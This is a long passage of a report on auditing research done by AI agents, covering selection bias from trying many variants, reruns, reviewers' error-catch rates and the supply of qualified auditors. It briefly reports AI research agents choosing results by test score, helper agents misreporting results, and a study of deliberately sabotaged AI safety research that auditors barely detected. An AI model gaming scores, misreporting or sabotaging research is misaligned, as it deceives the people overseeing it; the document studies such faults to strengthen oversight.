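Suppose an agent in the example laboratory tries 20 ways of ordering the training documents, and none of them makes a difference. The true score of the baseline and of every variant is 70%. Scores of single runs vary by chance with a standard deviation of 0.8 points, so about two thirds of runs score between 69.2% and 70.8%. The agent runs each variant once and writes up the best one.

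If it had tried only one variant, the expected gain would be zero. But the more variants it tries, the more likely it is that at least one scores well by chance. If the noise follows a bell curve, the best of 20 scores is expected to be 1.87 standard deviations above the true value, or about 1.5 points (1.87 × 0.8).

| Variants tried | Expected lead of the best, in standard deviations | In points, with noise of 0.8 |
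|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.2 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 2.0 |

The final report might read, "Ordering documents from shortest to longest raises accuracy from 70.0% to 71.5%." Both numbers are accurate and match the code. A careful reader might calculate that a single run would beat the true baseline by this much by chance only about 3% of the time. But the agent ran 20 variants, and the best of 20 would do so about 47% of the time.

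The auditor who opens the log of all 20 runs might find these scores, sorted from best to worst:

71.5, 71.1, 70.9, 70.7, 70.6, 70.5, 70.4, 70.3, 70.2, 70.1, 69.9, 69.8, 69.7, 69.6, 69.5, 69.4, 69.3, 69.1, 68.9, 68.5

The average is 70.0, exactly the baseline. Half the variants did better than the baseline and half did worse, and the worst is as far below it as the best is above. The winning score isn't an outlier either. This is what 20 runs with no real effect should look like. The winner could still be one good idea among 19 useless ones, but its original score is no longer evidence that it works.

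The auditor asks for five runs each of the winner and the baseline, all with new seeds. Averaging five runs reduces the noise from 0.8 to about 0.36 points, and the difference between the two averages has a standard deviation of about 0.5. If the gain was luck, the difference will probably be within one point of zero. If the true gain is 1.5 points, the difference will probably be between 0.5 and 2.5. If the result is between 0.5 and 1, the auditor needs more runs. The average must exclude the original 71.5 because the agent selected it for being high.

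New test questions wouldn't be a good substitute for new training runs. If the luck came from the training seed, the winning model really is slightly better than the others and will do well on new questions too. Only retraining can rule out the order of the documents as the cause of its advantage.

The same calculation applies to tuning. An agent that tries 20 settings for its own method and one for the baseline can expect a lead of 1.5 points even if the settings make no difference.

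Luo and colleagues found that both of the research systems they tested were prone to this fault, using test scores to decide what to report. They took sets of five candidate experiments and swapped the test scores so that the candidates with the worst training and validation results had the best test scores. The AI Scientist v2 never chose the candidate with the worst training and validation results before the swap, but chose it 49% of the time afterward. For Agent Laboratory, the share rose from 1% to 10%.

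The auditor compares the number of jobs in the computing platform's records with the number of runs in the report and asks the team to explain any difference. Some missing runs will be harmless, such as those that crashed before producing a score. An agent may also have a good reason to abandon a line of work, as long as it decided to do so before seeing the test scores.

### Does the main result survive a rerun?

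Starace and colleagues provide a good model for this step. They required each attempt to reproduce a paper to include a single script that generated the results. They then copied the files to a new machine and ran the script there, to tell freshly calculated results from numbers the agent had typed in. They allowed up to 12 hours for this, but the agents' scripts took 5.5 minutes on average.

An auditor should first run the command with the original seed to test whether the code produces the reported number. Small differences are normal because some calculations vary between machines. The auditor should then run it with new seeds to test whether the result depends on luck. If training takes days, the auditor can start by scoring the saved model again and retrain it in the background. Retraining may delay the verdict, but it takes little of the auditor's time.

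Writing new code from the report alone would be a stronger test than rerunning the original code, which repeats any mistakes in it, but it is far too slow for a routine audit. Starace and colleagues estimate that reproducing a paper from scratch takes an expert at least several days. They asked people who had or were studying for machine learning PhDs to try it, with three attempts at each paper. On three of the papers, the best attempts averaged a score of 41% after 48 hours of work. AI agents can now do some of this work.

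Human researchers often fail to provide a working rerun command too. Starace and colleagues found that the original code released for the 20 papers was often incomplete or contained bugs, even though the papers were among the most highly rated at a leading conference. A laboratory that requires the command from its agents is asking for more than the field normally expects of people.

### Does the conclusion follow?

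A project can pass every mechanical check and still reach a bad conclusion. Kirgis and colleagues read all the code their agents had saved and the raw record of the agents' exchanges with the AI model. They found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments to make the results look better. Helper agents misreported results five times, but the lead agent caught all five errors before the final draft. The agents also supplied a script to reproduce every result.

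The experts rejected both papers anyway. In the detector project, the agent tried several signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could work. Viet Nguyen, who had worked on the original paper, called this "a huge leap". The evidence showed only that the six statistics the agent had designed didn't work in its tests.

These verdicts warrant caution because they cover only two papers, and because the experts knew that an AI had written the papers and had already answered the same questions in their own way. But Kirgis and colleagues repeated the detector project with a different AI model and different software, and saw much the same failures, although the new agent did find a dataset with real differences to test on.

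The auditor should write down the narrowest conclusion that the evidence supports, compare it with the one in the report, and then determine which of the two the decision depends on. "Removing near-duplicates helped this small model on this benchmark" may justify a larger experiment, but it doesn't justify changing the training data for the laboratory's next large model. The auditor can't rely on caveats in the report to settle this. The agents in the Kirgis study responded to criticism by adding more caveats, until one expert found it hard to tell what the agents had done and found.

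The verdict should depend on whether a fault changes the main conclusion, not on whether the auditor found any faults, because almost every project has some. *To Err Is Human* (2025) used an AI checker on 2,500 published papers from two leading machine learning conferences and a journal, and counted an average of 4.7 mistakes per paper. The auditor also needs to be able to answer "can't tell". A project with missing logs may be sound, but passing it would mean approving work that nobody could examine.

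### Why some steps need experienced researchers

A junior engineer can check whether the test questions appear in the training files, whether the stored result matches the report, and how many jobs ran. These steps have definite answers and take 4.75 of the eight hours. The other steps require knowing what a good project would have contained.

PaperBench shows that much of the expertise goes into deciding what to check. An expert could check a written requirement in minutes, but writing the requirements for each paper took several weeks and the help of one of its authors. Starace and colleagues also found it hard to train other people to write them well. An auditor faces a similar task when deciding which comparison a project should have made.

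Experience also helps an auditor recognise which faults matter. The AI reviewers in the Kirgis study raised many of the same problems as the human experts, including the hand-picked data that the experts considered most damning. But they listed these among many minor complaints, and the agents gave them all similar weight. A junior engineer with a long checklist could easily do the same and return a page of small corrections to a project that should be rejected.

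Finally, an experienced researcher has some idea of what result to expect. If the near-duplicates filter raised arithmetic accuracy from 62% to 75%, a junior engineer might be impressed, but someone who has trained many small models would probably suspect a mistake and recheck the test data.

Dividing the work this way would reduce the experienced researcher's share of an audit to 3.25 hours. If experienced researchers supply all of the example laboratory's 120 auditor-hours, they could cover 36 audits a week instead of 15, but the laboratory would need another 171 hours of junior engineers' time. This estimate is optimistic because it leaves no time for the researcher and the engineer to discuss what they found. The researcher will also sometimes need to open the code, since a strange result may be the first sign that an earlier check missed something.

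## How often expert reviewers catch errors

In trials of medical peer review, expert reviewers found between a quarter and a third of the weaknesses that researchers had planted in test papers. The evidence for machine learning is less direct and comes mostly from two experiments in which separate committees judged the same conference papers.

### Measuring a catch rate

A catch rate is the share of real errors that a reviewer finds. Nobody can calculate it in everyday reviewing, because the total number of errors is unknown. Researchers therefore insert errors into a paper, send it to reviewers and count how many the reviewers report. The result depends heavily on which errors they insert, since a reviewer who spots every arithmetic mistake may still miss a badly chosen comparison.

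A reviewer who objects to everything will catch every fault, so a high catch rate alone doesn't make a reviewer useful. The table compares two reviewers to a coin toss on 100 hypothetical projects, 20 of which have a serious fault.

| | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | Faulty projects caught | Sound projects rejected | Faulty share of the projects that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient reviewer | 30% | 5% | 6 | 4 | 16% (14 of 90) |
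| Strict reviewer | 80% | 40% | 16 | 32 | 8% (4 of 52) |
| Coin toss | 50% | 50% | 10 | 40 | 20% (10 of 50) |

The coin toss catches more faulty projects than the lenient reviewer does, but the projects it passes are as likely to be faulty as unchecked ones. The strict reviewer passes the fewest faulty projects but rejects 32 sound ones, which someone then has to re-examine or abandon.

False alarms are harder to count than caught errors. Researchers can plant errors in a paper and count how many a reviewer catches, but a complaint about anything else may be a false alarm or a genuine error that was already in the paper. *To Err Is Human* had people examine all 316 mistakes that its AI checker reported in 60 published papers. They confirmed 263, so about 17% of the reports were false alarms. In a separate test, the checker found 60% of 90 planted mistakes. Litvak tested AI systems on psychology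 papers, and the best one caught 71 of the 100 planted errors, but Litvak didn't measure false alarms.

People may also disagree about whether a real mistake matters. Of the 263 confirmed mistakes, the AI checker rated 76 as substantive and the human reviewers rated 86 as substantive, but only 62 received that rating from both. A laboratory that wants to measure its auditors' catch rate has to decide first which mistakes count.

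### Planted errors in medical papers

Godlee, Gale and Martyn (1998) took a paper that a medical journal had accepted, added eight weaknesses with its authors' permission, and sent it to 420 of the journal's reviewers. The 221 who replied commented on an average of two weaknesses. None found more than five, according to the summary of the trial in the Peer Review Congress' *1997 Abstracts* (1997).

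The trial tested whether reviewers do better when they don't know who wrote a paper, or when they have to sign their reports. Neither changed how many weaknesses they found. One group didn't know it was in a study, and its results didn't differ significantly from the others', so the artificial setting probably doesn't explain the low scores. Reviewers who didn't know who wrote the paper were less likely to recommend rejection, although the statistical evidence for this was borderline.

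The BMJ, a general medical journal, later ran a larger trial with about 600 reviewers. The organisers inserted nine major and five minor errors into each of three published reports of randomised trials. Reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or 29% to 33% (Schroter, Black and colleagues, *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability to detect them?*, 2008).

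Reviewers most often caught biased randomisation, a faulty way of deciding which participants go into which group. This is one of the first things a reader of a randomised trial should check. Over 60% of the reviewers who rejected a paper mentioned it, compared with fewer than 40% of the other reviewers. Schroter and colleagues warn that reviewers were particularly likely to miss errors related to a study's context.

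The BMJ trial also tested training. After reviewing the first paper, one group attended a one-day workshop, another worked through a self-taught package, and the rest received no training. *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2004) reports the results.

| Average number of major errors found, out of nine | Self-taught package | Workshop | No training |
|---|---|---|---|
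| Second paper, two to three months after training | 3.14 | 2.96 | 2.13 |
| Third paper, about six months later | 3.37 | 3.18 | 2.71 |

Training helped reviewers find about one more error in the second paper. By the third paper the difference had shrunk and was no longer statistically significant after adjustment. Cochrane's *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?* (2023), a review of ten trials, found only one that measured error detection. In that trial, trained reviewers found 3.25 of nine errors and untrained reviewers found 2.7. These figures closely match the BMJ results for the third paper, so they probably come from the same trial and aren't independent confirmation.

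Training also made reviewers more likely to recommend rejection. For the second paper, 92% of the self-taught group and 84% of the workshop group did so, compared with 76% of those without training. Because every test paper deserved rejection, the trial can't show whether training improved reviewers' judgment or just made them harsher.

Most reviewers reached the right verdict even though they missed most of the errors, because one serious error is enough to reject a paper. A reviewer with a 29% chance of spotting each error has about a 5% chance of missing all nine (0.71 to the ninth power), but a 71% chance of missing the only serious error in a paper. This calculation is rough, since some errors are much easier to find than others, but it suggests that an AI-run project with one fatal flaw, such as a missing baseline, is much harder to judge correctly than the BMJ's test papers were.

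The BMJ figures could be too low or too high. Some reviewers may have stopped looking once they had found enough errors to reject the paper, so the figures would understate how many they could catch. Others found the original articles online, and either assumed that a published paper must be sound or suspected tampering and looked harder. Reviewers who dropped out after the first paper had found fewer errors in it, on average, than those who stayed (2.11 against 2.67), so the later averages come from a group that was better at finding errors than the one that started.

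Reviewers don't seem to catch naturally occurring faults any more reliably than planted ones. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a study in which reviewers identified only a fifth of the reporting deficiencies in a set of randomised trials.

### Two committees judging the same papers

Recent tests that plant errors in machine learning papers have mostly measured AI reviewers. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) planted 180 errors in such papers. The two best systems caught 84% of the errors in one broad category, while two systems tuned for reviewing machine learning papers caught less than 3% of all the errors. These results vary too much for any single figure from the tests to be used as an estimate of the human catch rate.

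There is better evidence on how consistently reviewers judge machine learning papers. In 2014 the NeurIPS organisers sent about a tenth of the submissions to two independent committees (Cortes and Lawrence, *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, 2021). The 2021 organisers repeated the experiment with more papers (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?*, 2023).

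| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers judged twice | 166 | 882 |
| Both committees accepted | 22 | 99 |
| Only one committee accepted | 43 | 203 |
| Neither committee accepted | 101 | 580 |
| Share with conflicting decisions | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Share expected if both committees decided at random | 37.5% | 35.1% |

In both years, about half of the papers that one committee accepted would have been rejected by the other. Committees confirmed rejections far more often, about 85% of the time in 2021. But most of that gap comes from the low acceptance rate, because committees deciding at random would have confirmed 77% of rejections and only 23% of acceptances.

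The overall 2021 disagreement rate depends on how one counts. Committees marked some decisions as borderline, and counting those as agreement lowers the rate to 16%. The 580 papers that neither committee accepted include 118 that authors withdrew after seeing the first reviews, and excluding these raises the rate to 26.6%. *The Review Lottery* (2026) estimates the noise in reviews at ICLR, another large machine learning conference. Its simulated pairs of committees disagreed at about the same rate as the committees in the 2021 experiment, so the disagreement is unlikely to be peculiar to NeurIPS.

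If every paper had one right verdict, one of the two committees must have been wrong each time they disagreed. In 2021 they disagreed on 23% of papers, so their average error rate would be at least 11.5%. The real figure could be much higher, because both committees can make the same mistake. Cortes and Lawrence give the example of committees that choose papers by counting their references, and so agree perfectly but choose badly.

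But a conference paper may have no single right verdict, because reviewers judge whether it is new and interesting as well as whether it is sound. Cortes and Lawrence adjusted the 2014 scores for how harsh or lenient each reviewer generally was, and estimated that about half of the remaining variation was opinion that other reviewers didn't share. Opinion matters much less when an auditor has to decide whether test data leaked into training.

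Some of the 2021 results bear more directly on audits. The conference accepted a paper if either committee did, unless someone found a fatal flaw. Four papers that one committee had accepted were rejected for such a flaw, including one that the committee had chosen as a highlight of the conference. In two more cases, the committees disagreed about whether a flaw was fatal. These cases are few compared with the 203 conflicting decisions, so most of the disagreement was probably about merit. But they include only the flaws that somebody noticed, and if the reviewers missed as much as those in the medical trials, other flaws would have gone undetected.

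Committees also had to flag papers that raised ethical concerns. One set of committees flagged 23 papers and the other flagged 22, but both flagged only three of the same papers. If every flag was justified and the committees worked independently, each set caught about 13% of the papers that deserved a flag. Beygelzimer and colleagues attribute the mismatch to uncertainty about what to flag. A laboratory can reduce that uncertainty by writing down what its auditors should report.

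Agreement within a committee was a poor sign that the committee was right. In 24 cases, every member of one committee wanted to accept a paper that every member of the other wanted to reject. The correlation between the two committees' average scores rose only from 0.575, when reviewers first submitted them, to 0.586, after reviewers had read the authors' replies and talked to each other. A laboratory that wants a second opinion on an audit should get it from someone who hasn't heard the first opinion.

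Seven years later, Cortes and Lawrence looked up how often other researchers had cited the 2014 submissions. Among accepted papers, the reviewers' scores had no relation to later citations, but among rejected papers, those with lower scores had fewer citations. Although citations measure influence rather than soundness, this result is encouraging for auditors. An audit only has to separate bad projects from acceptable ones, and reviewers seemed to be better at that than at ranking good papers.

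### Invented citations in accepted papers

Reviewers also miss errors that take no expertise to find. GPTZero, which makes software for detecting AI-written text, examined 4,841 of the 5,290 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025. At least three reviewers had read each paper, but GPTZero found at least 100 invented citations across 51 of them, according to The Decoder's *Over 100 fake citations slip through peer review at top AI conference*. One paper cited work by "John Doe and Jane Smith", and another had 15 invented references, some with placeholder letters instead of an identification number.

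GPTZero used the analysis to promote its citation-checking product, so it had a commercial reason to find as many invented citations as possible. But readers can check whether a cited paper exists, which makes this finding easier to verify than most complaints about a paper. The finding concerns about 1% of the papers examined. Calculating a catch rate would also require knowing how many invented citations the reviewers caught, including those in papers that the conference rejected.

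An invented citation shows that somebody, probably using an AI system, put text into the paper without checking it, and that several reviewers either didn't look at the reference list or didn't think the citation worth mentioning. It doesn't show that the paper's results are wrong, and GPTZero didn't check the results. Auditors of AI-run research would do well to spend a few minutes looking through the references for the same sign of unchecked text.

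### Would a paid audit do better?

The reviewers in these studies often worked in a hurry, with only the paper in front of them. The BMJ didn't pay its reviewers for the trial, and NeurIPS doesn't pay its committees. *(Errors in statistical tests)3*, which discusses errors in health research, adds that reviewers seldom have the data or the code and realistically wouldn't have time to check them if they did. An auditor with eight paid hours and the full project files has advantages that none of these reviewers had.

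None of these trials compared paid reviewers with unpaid ones, so the effect of pay is unknown. There is some evidence that haste matters, since reviewers who submitted after the deadline at NeurIPS in 2014 wrote shorter reviews and gave higher scores with less confidence. But the BMJ's reviewers spent less time on the third paper than on either of the first two and still found slightly more of its errors. The papers differed, so this is weak evidence, but it doesn't support the idea that more time alone would have raised the catch rate.

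There is better evidence that access to code and logs helps. The AI auditor that Luo and colleagues tested caught far more faults when it had these as well as the paper, and human auditors should benefit from them too. However, missing files can't explain why reviewers in the medical trials missed about 70% of the major errors, because the organisers had put those errors into the text of the papers the reviewers read.

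The most direct test of auditors with full access also gave the most discouraging result. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026), auditors with varying experience of machine learning had AI help and 90 minutes per project, but were little better than chance at telling deliberately corrupted research from sound research. Auditors might do better in an eight-hour audit, which allows over five times as long, and honest mistakes may be easier to find than deliberately hidden faults. But auditors who are tired, or who rarely come across a fault, may do worse than people in a trial.

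Until a laboratory has measured how many errors its own auditors catch, it could plan with catch rates of 30%, which is close to the BMJ result, and 60%, which is a guess at what auditors might achieve with more time and full access. If one in five of the example laboratory's projects has a serious fault, the 15 projects it picks at random to audit each week will include three faulty ones on average.

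| | Catch rate of 30% | Catch rate of 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty projects found in a week | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| Auditor-hours for each one found | 133 | 67 |
| Faulty projects not found, out of 30 | 29.1 | 28.2 |

If the auditors also raise a false alarm on one in ten of the sound projects they audit, they will wrongly reject 1.2 projects a week. At the lower catch rate, more than half of their rejections would be mistakes, so a team whose project fails an audit would have good reason to ask for the evidence. Doubling the catch rate would halve the number of audits needed to find each fault, but it would barely change the number of faults that go undetected, because the laboratory audits only one project in ten.

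## Finding and training people who can audit

An auditor needs enough research experience to judge the work, some knowledge of the laboratory's systems, and permission to see its secrets, and must not be involved in the project. Few people meet all four conditions, and most of those who do are busy with their own research.

### Who qualifies

Bodkin and colleagues want auditors to be as qualified as specialists in the subject. They would also give outside auditors the same introduction as new technical staff, including access to source code, internal documents and training materials, because even a specialist has to learn how a particular laboratory works.

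Auditors must be independent, which rules out many of the people who already have this knowledge. Under the same proposal, auditors must withdraw if they contributed to the work or supervised it, and each team's auditors should change from time to time. If four people at the example laboratory understand its training data and three of them advised on the near-duplicates filter, only one can audit that project.

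Outside auditors face stricter conditions. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that independent organisations use confidential information to check the safety and security claims of leading AI companies. They think a company's internal auditors are too close to it to reassure outsiders. The example laboratory would need outside auditors if it wanted a regulator or a customer to believe a claim about the safety of its next model. It doesn't need them to find out whether its filter works, since a wrong answer would mostly harm the laboratory itself.

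Many experts own shares in the companies that need auditing. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from directly holding shares in the company they audit, but let other team members keep theirs if they disclose them. Excluding every shareholder could leave too few auditors, and former employees of private companies often can't sell their shares quickly. They would also let people who have recently left a company do a narrow technical task in its audit, but not lead it.

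Audit firms also need enough clients to be able to lose one. Rules in other industries often treat a client as a threat to independence once it provides 10% or 15% of a firm's fees. A firm would need at least seven clients to stay within a 15% limit and ten to stay within a 10% limit, and there are few leading AI companies. The limit for firms auditing AI companies may have to be higher, or the firms may also have to take on other work.

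Secrecy and legal risk reduce the pool of auditors further. Export controls may prevent foreign nationals from seeing some information, and companies may not want to share an auditor with a competitor. Brundage and colleagues also warn that auditors may turn down the riskiest systems, because a lawsuit could cost them far more than they earn.

The next table shows how quickly these conditions reduce the number of people who qualify. All of its percentages are invented, and each applies to the people who remain after the row above.

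| Condition | Share who meet it | People left |
|---|---|---|
| Experienced machine learning researcher outside the company | | 1,000 |
| Knows this kind of research well | 20% | 200 |
| Has no shares in the company, recent job there or part in the work | 60% | 120 |
| May see the company's secrets | 70% | 84 |
| Is free for the next three months | 10% | 8 |

Those eight people would still have to learn the company's systems. Persuading another tenth of the 84 to make time would double the number of auditors much more quickly than training another 1,000 researchers would.

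### How many there are

No one has a reliable count of people who could audit machine learning research. The available figures count related groups.

*AI safety field growth analysis 2025* estimates that about 600 full-time equivalents worked on technical AI safety in 2025, up from about 300 in 2022. Another 500 did non-technical work, up from 100. The author built the estimate from a list of known organisations and acknowledges missing some. The technical figure probably includes people at the companies that need auditing, and certainly includes people whose expertise would be little use in a given audit.

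The example laboratory would need 30 full-time auditors to cover all of its projects. That is 5% of the 600, so 20 such laboratories would need all of them. The number of technical safety researchers grew by about 26% a year between 2022 and 2025. That is fast for a profession but much slower than the growth in output at some of the organisations described earlier, where it doubled in a year.

But most research audits don't need a safety specialist. Somebody who has spent years training language models could audit the near-duplicates project without any experience in AI safety. Conference records give a rough idea of how large this wider group is. *A Novice-Reviewer Experiment to Address Scarcity of Qualified Reviewers in Large Conferences* (Stelmakh, Shah and colleagues, 2020) reports that the main pool of reviewers at ICML 2020 had 3,012 members. The organisers had invited about 2,060 of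 them for their experience, their past reviewing or a personal recommendation. The other 952 were volunteers, who needed at least two papers at leading conferences and some reviewing experience.

So there were at least a few thousand experienced reviewers in 2020, and there are surely more now. But the ICML figure leaves out researchers who didn't review for that conference, includes many who have never worked with large models, and doesn't show how many would agree to audit. Brundage and colleagues recommend that companies, insurers and philanthropists pay for regular public estimates of how much auditing the field can do. Until those exist, a laboratory will learn more from asking 20 suitable people whether they are available than from any of these totals.

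### What else these people could be doing

Conference reviewing takes a lot of expert time. In 2020, ICML assigned each paper three reviewers from its main pool, who handled an average of 5.4 papers each. At those rates, the 24,661 submissions in 2026 would need about 74,000 reviews and 13,700 reviewers. At three hours each, the reviews would take 222,000 hours, enough for the example laboratory to audit everything it produces for three and a half years. The comparison is a little unfair to conferences, because their reviews also give authors advice, but it shows that changing how researchers spend their time could matter as much as adding more researchers.

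Outside audits of whole companies are a newer source of competition for auditors. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of audit, each giving more confidence than the last, and call their cost estimates very uncertain.

| Level | Length | What the auditors do | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A few weeks to a few months | Test one system, interview key staff and largely trust what the company says | $300,000 to $600,000 |
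| 2 | Months at least | Examine samples of training logs, interview staff across the company and repeat some of its tests | $1 million or more |
| 3 | Several years | Follow major decisions as they happen, with authority to examine anything | Several million dollars a year |
| 4 | Continuous | Look for deliberate deception, using several independent teams and unannounced inspections | Several million dollars a year |

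Brundage and colleagues recommend level 2 as the near-term goal for the leading companies, and consider levels 3 and 4 impossible for now. The difference between levels 1 and 2 matters for research because a level 1 audit would probably miss a gap between what a company's documents describe and what its staff do, while a level 2 audit should catch a company that reports only its most favourable test results.

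At the $100 an hour used earlier for an auditor, $1 million pays for five people for a year. At $300 an hour, it pays for fewer than two. Auditing ten companies once a year at level 2 would therefore employ between 17 and 50 people, even if none of the money went to computing. That isn't many, but these audits need the same experienced people that a laboratory would want for its most important projects.

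In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI committed to bringing in independent evaluators with access similar to an employee's, and Anthropic called on governments to require such access. Illinois's SB 315 requires outside audits from 2028. California's auditor registry doesn't train auditors, though it may make qualified people easier to find.

The organisations that would supply these evaluators are new and small, as Bodkin and colleagues point out, and most depend on the companies' goodwill for access. Larger firms could take on part of the work. Brundage and colleagues suggest partnerships in which accountants, lawyers or security testers work alongside AI specialists. A law firm can examine how a company made a release decision, which would leave the machine learning researchers more time for the experiments.

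### Learning to judge work that AI now does

Researchers mostly learn to judge experiments by running their own. Someone who has lost a week to a faulty data-loading script will look for that fault in other people's projects. If AI agents write the scripts and fix the faults, new researchers may never get this practice. The effect on auditing would take years to appear, since an auditor with five years' experience in 2031 will have started work in 2026.

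The best evidence that AI help can interfere with learning comes from an experiment on programmers. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 people two short tasks using Trio, a Python library none of them had used before. A randomly chosen half could consult an AI assistant that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

The group with AI scored an average of 4.15 points lower on a 27-point quiz. Shen and Tamkin report this difference as 17%, although 4.15 out of 27 is closer to 15%. The AI group didn't finish significantly faster on average, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. However, everyone with AI completed the second task, while four of the 26 people without it ran out of time.

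The gap was widest on questions about finding and diagnosing errors, the skill an auditor needs most. People without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and had to resolve them alone. Shen and Tamkin hadn't planned this comparison in advance, so it is weaker evidence than the overall result. People with seven or more years of coding experience also scored lower with AI, so the overall gap didn't depend on inexperience.

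How people used the assistant seemed to matter a great deal.

| Use of the AI assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then handed over the work | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
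| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

The groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach, so those who asked for explanations may already have been better at learning. Still, the first and last groups both let the AI write their code, and the last group took only four and a half minutes longer. Since it would add little time, a laboratory could reasonably ask its junior staff to question an agent about its code before accepting it, even if the benefit turned out to be small.

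Getting people to practise without AI may be harder. In the first pilot of the experiment, 35% of the people in the group without AI used it anyway. In the second, about 25% did, despite explicit warnings. Shen and Tamkin solved the problem by switching recruitment platforms and recording participants' screens. Most employers would hesitate to record their employees' screens.

The experiment lasted about an hour and tested people on a programming library, so it can't show how years of working with AI affect someone's judgement of research. The assistant was GPT-4o, an older chat model. Shen and Tamkin expect the loss to be larger with agents, which require less thought from the user, but they didn't test this. Tamkin works at Anthropic, and Shen did the research in its fellowship programme. Anthropic sells coding assistants, so it had no obvious commercial reason to want this result.

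Some developers report the opposite experience. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (Choudhuri, 2026) surveyed 331 developers at Microsoft, and 36.9% described doing work that had previously been beyond them. Some said they had learned new skills with AI. The survey asked what AI had made possible, so it was likely to attract success stories, and it didn't test what the developers had learned. Self-reports still have some value here, because in Shen and Tamkin's experiment the people without AI said they had learned more and also scored higher on the quiz.

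Both results could be true, because AI may help people start on an unfamiliar subject while making them slower to master it. A laboratory could then end up with many people who can direct an agent in a field but few who can recognize its mistakes, which auditing requires.

Young people also need jobs in which to learn. Economists at Stanford University have found that employment of young workers has fallen behind in the occupations most exposed to AI. Remote work may explain this instead, because many of these jobs can be done from home and employers may be less willing to hire beginners they would have to train at a distance. If remote work is the cause, a laboratory could address the problem by training people in person. Under either explanation, fewer beginners would gain the experience that auditing requires. However, these occupations are broad, and hiring by AI laboratories may follow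 a different pattern.

Chan and colleagues recommend that companies track how many researchers they employ and how those researchers spend their time. The headcount is fairly easy to collect, and outsiders can estimate it from public sources. Time records take more effort but would be more useful for planning audits. A laboratory might keep all 50 of its researchers and still lose its future auditors if none of them has run an experiment by hand for two years.

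### Can novices do it?

The most encouraging evidence comes from ICML 2020, where Stelmakh and colleagues invited master's students, junior PhD students and recent graduates, mostly from five leading American universities, to review one unpublished paper each. Of the 134 who did, the organisers chose the 52 who had written the best reviews, based partly on the opinions of the papers' authors. All 52 agreed to review for the conference. Only 12% of them would have met its usual requirements for volunteers.

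The conference gave the novices a senior researcher to contact, examples of good practice, and corrections to common mistakes in their first drafts. Senior members of the committee, who didn't know which reviewers were novices, then rated the reviews from 1 (below expectations) to 3 (above expectations). The novices averaged 2.26, the main pool 2.08, and the reviewers whom the organisers had invited for their experience 2.11. The novices' reviews were also two thirds longer, and the novices were more likely to update them after reading the authors' replies (61% against 43%).

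The comparison favoured the novices in several ways. They had three papers each, while the main pool averaged 5.4, and their papers matched their interests better. They may also have tried harder because it was their first conference. At NeurIPS 2020, first-time reviewers received better ratings than experienced ones without any special selection or mentoring, although the difference was smaller. The organisers never defined quality, so the raters may just have preferred long reviews.

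More importantly for auditing, nobody counted how many errors the novices caught. They might have written thorough, polite reviews and still failed to notice a missing baseline. Stelmakh and colleagues see novices as supplementing experienced reviewers, not replacing them, and suggest that junior reviewers check technical details such as proofs while senior ones judge a paper's wider importance.

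The selection method may still be worth copying, because training had only a modest effect on error detection in the BMJ trial, and much of that effect faded within six months. Stelmakh and colleagues instead had 134 applicants review papers and kept the best 39%. A laboratory could similarly give candidates an old project with known faults and hire those who find the serious ones.

Selecting and mentoring the novices also took little work. Selection took the organisers the equivalent of two to four working days. Mentoring all 52 novices took about half as much effort as one senior committee member's normal job of overseeing the reviews of about 20 papers. Stelmakh and colleagues think the same approach could produce several hundred reviewers.

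### Getting more hours from the people available

Dividing each audit between junior and senior staff is the quickest way to get more audits from the experienced auditors available. With the split described earlier, the example laboratory's experienced auditors could cover 36 projects a week, but they would need 171 hours of junior work, or about 19 hours from each of nine juniors. The juniors would also learn to find faults by tracing real ones, with an experienced colleague telling them which mattered. If the laboratory gave all the mechanical checks to AI instead, it would save the junior hours, but the juniors would miss this training.

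Universities could provide many junior auditors. Brundage and colleagues propose extra training and formal accreditation for graduate students, postdoctoral researchers and professors, many of whom already have the technical skills and could use the income. People without accreditation could do limited technical tasks under supervision. Some students will want jobs at the companies they audit, so conflict-of-interest rules would have to cover prospective employers too.

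Paying reviewers should draw some of them away from other work. At $100 an hour, the 1,080 hours a week that the example laboratory lacks would cost about $5.6 million a year. A large AI company could afford that, but it would have to find the equivalent of 27 full-time experts. If several companies try at once, they may spend much of the money bidding against each other for the same people. Higher pay would help more over several years, because it would give researchers a reason to make a career of auditing.

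Moving a laboratory's own researchers into auditing avoids the bidding. Suppose the example laboratory has 48 researchers and each spends one month a year as an auditor. Four of them would be auditing at any time, and at 40 hours each they could do 20 audits a week, compared with 15 now. But if each person needs the first week of a four-week turn to learn the job, the weekly total falls from 160 hours to 120, enough for only the same 15 audits as now. Turns of three months every three years would take the same share of each person's time and leave about 148 hours a week, enough for 18 audits.

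Bodkin and colleagues see rotating researchers through the audit team as a way to bring in knowledge of the research, and suggest that outside auditors could gain it through temporary placements. The researchers would have to avoid auditing projects they had worked on. They might also go easy on colleagues who will audit them next year, so the laboratory should have someone from outside the rotation repeat a few of their audits.

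## Setting an audit budget and choosing what to audit

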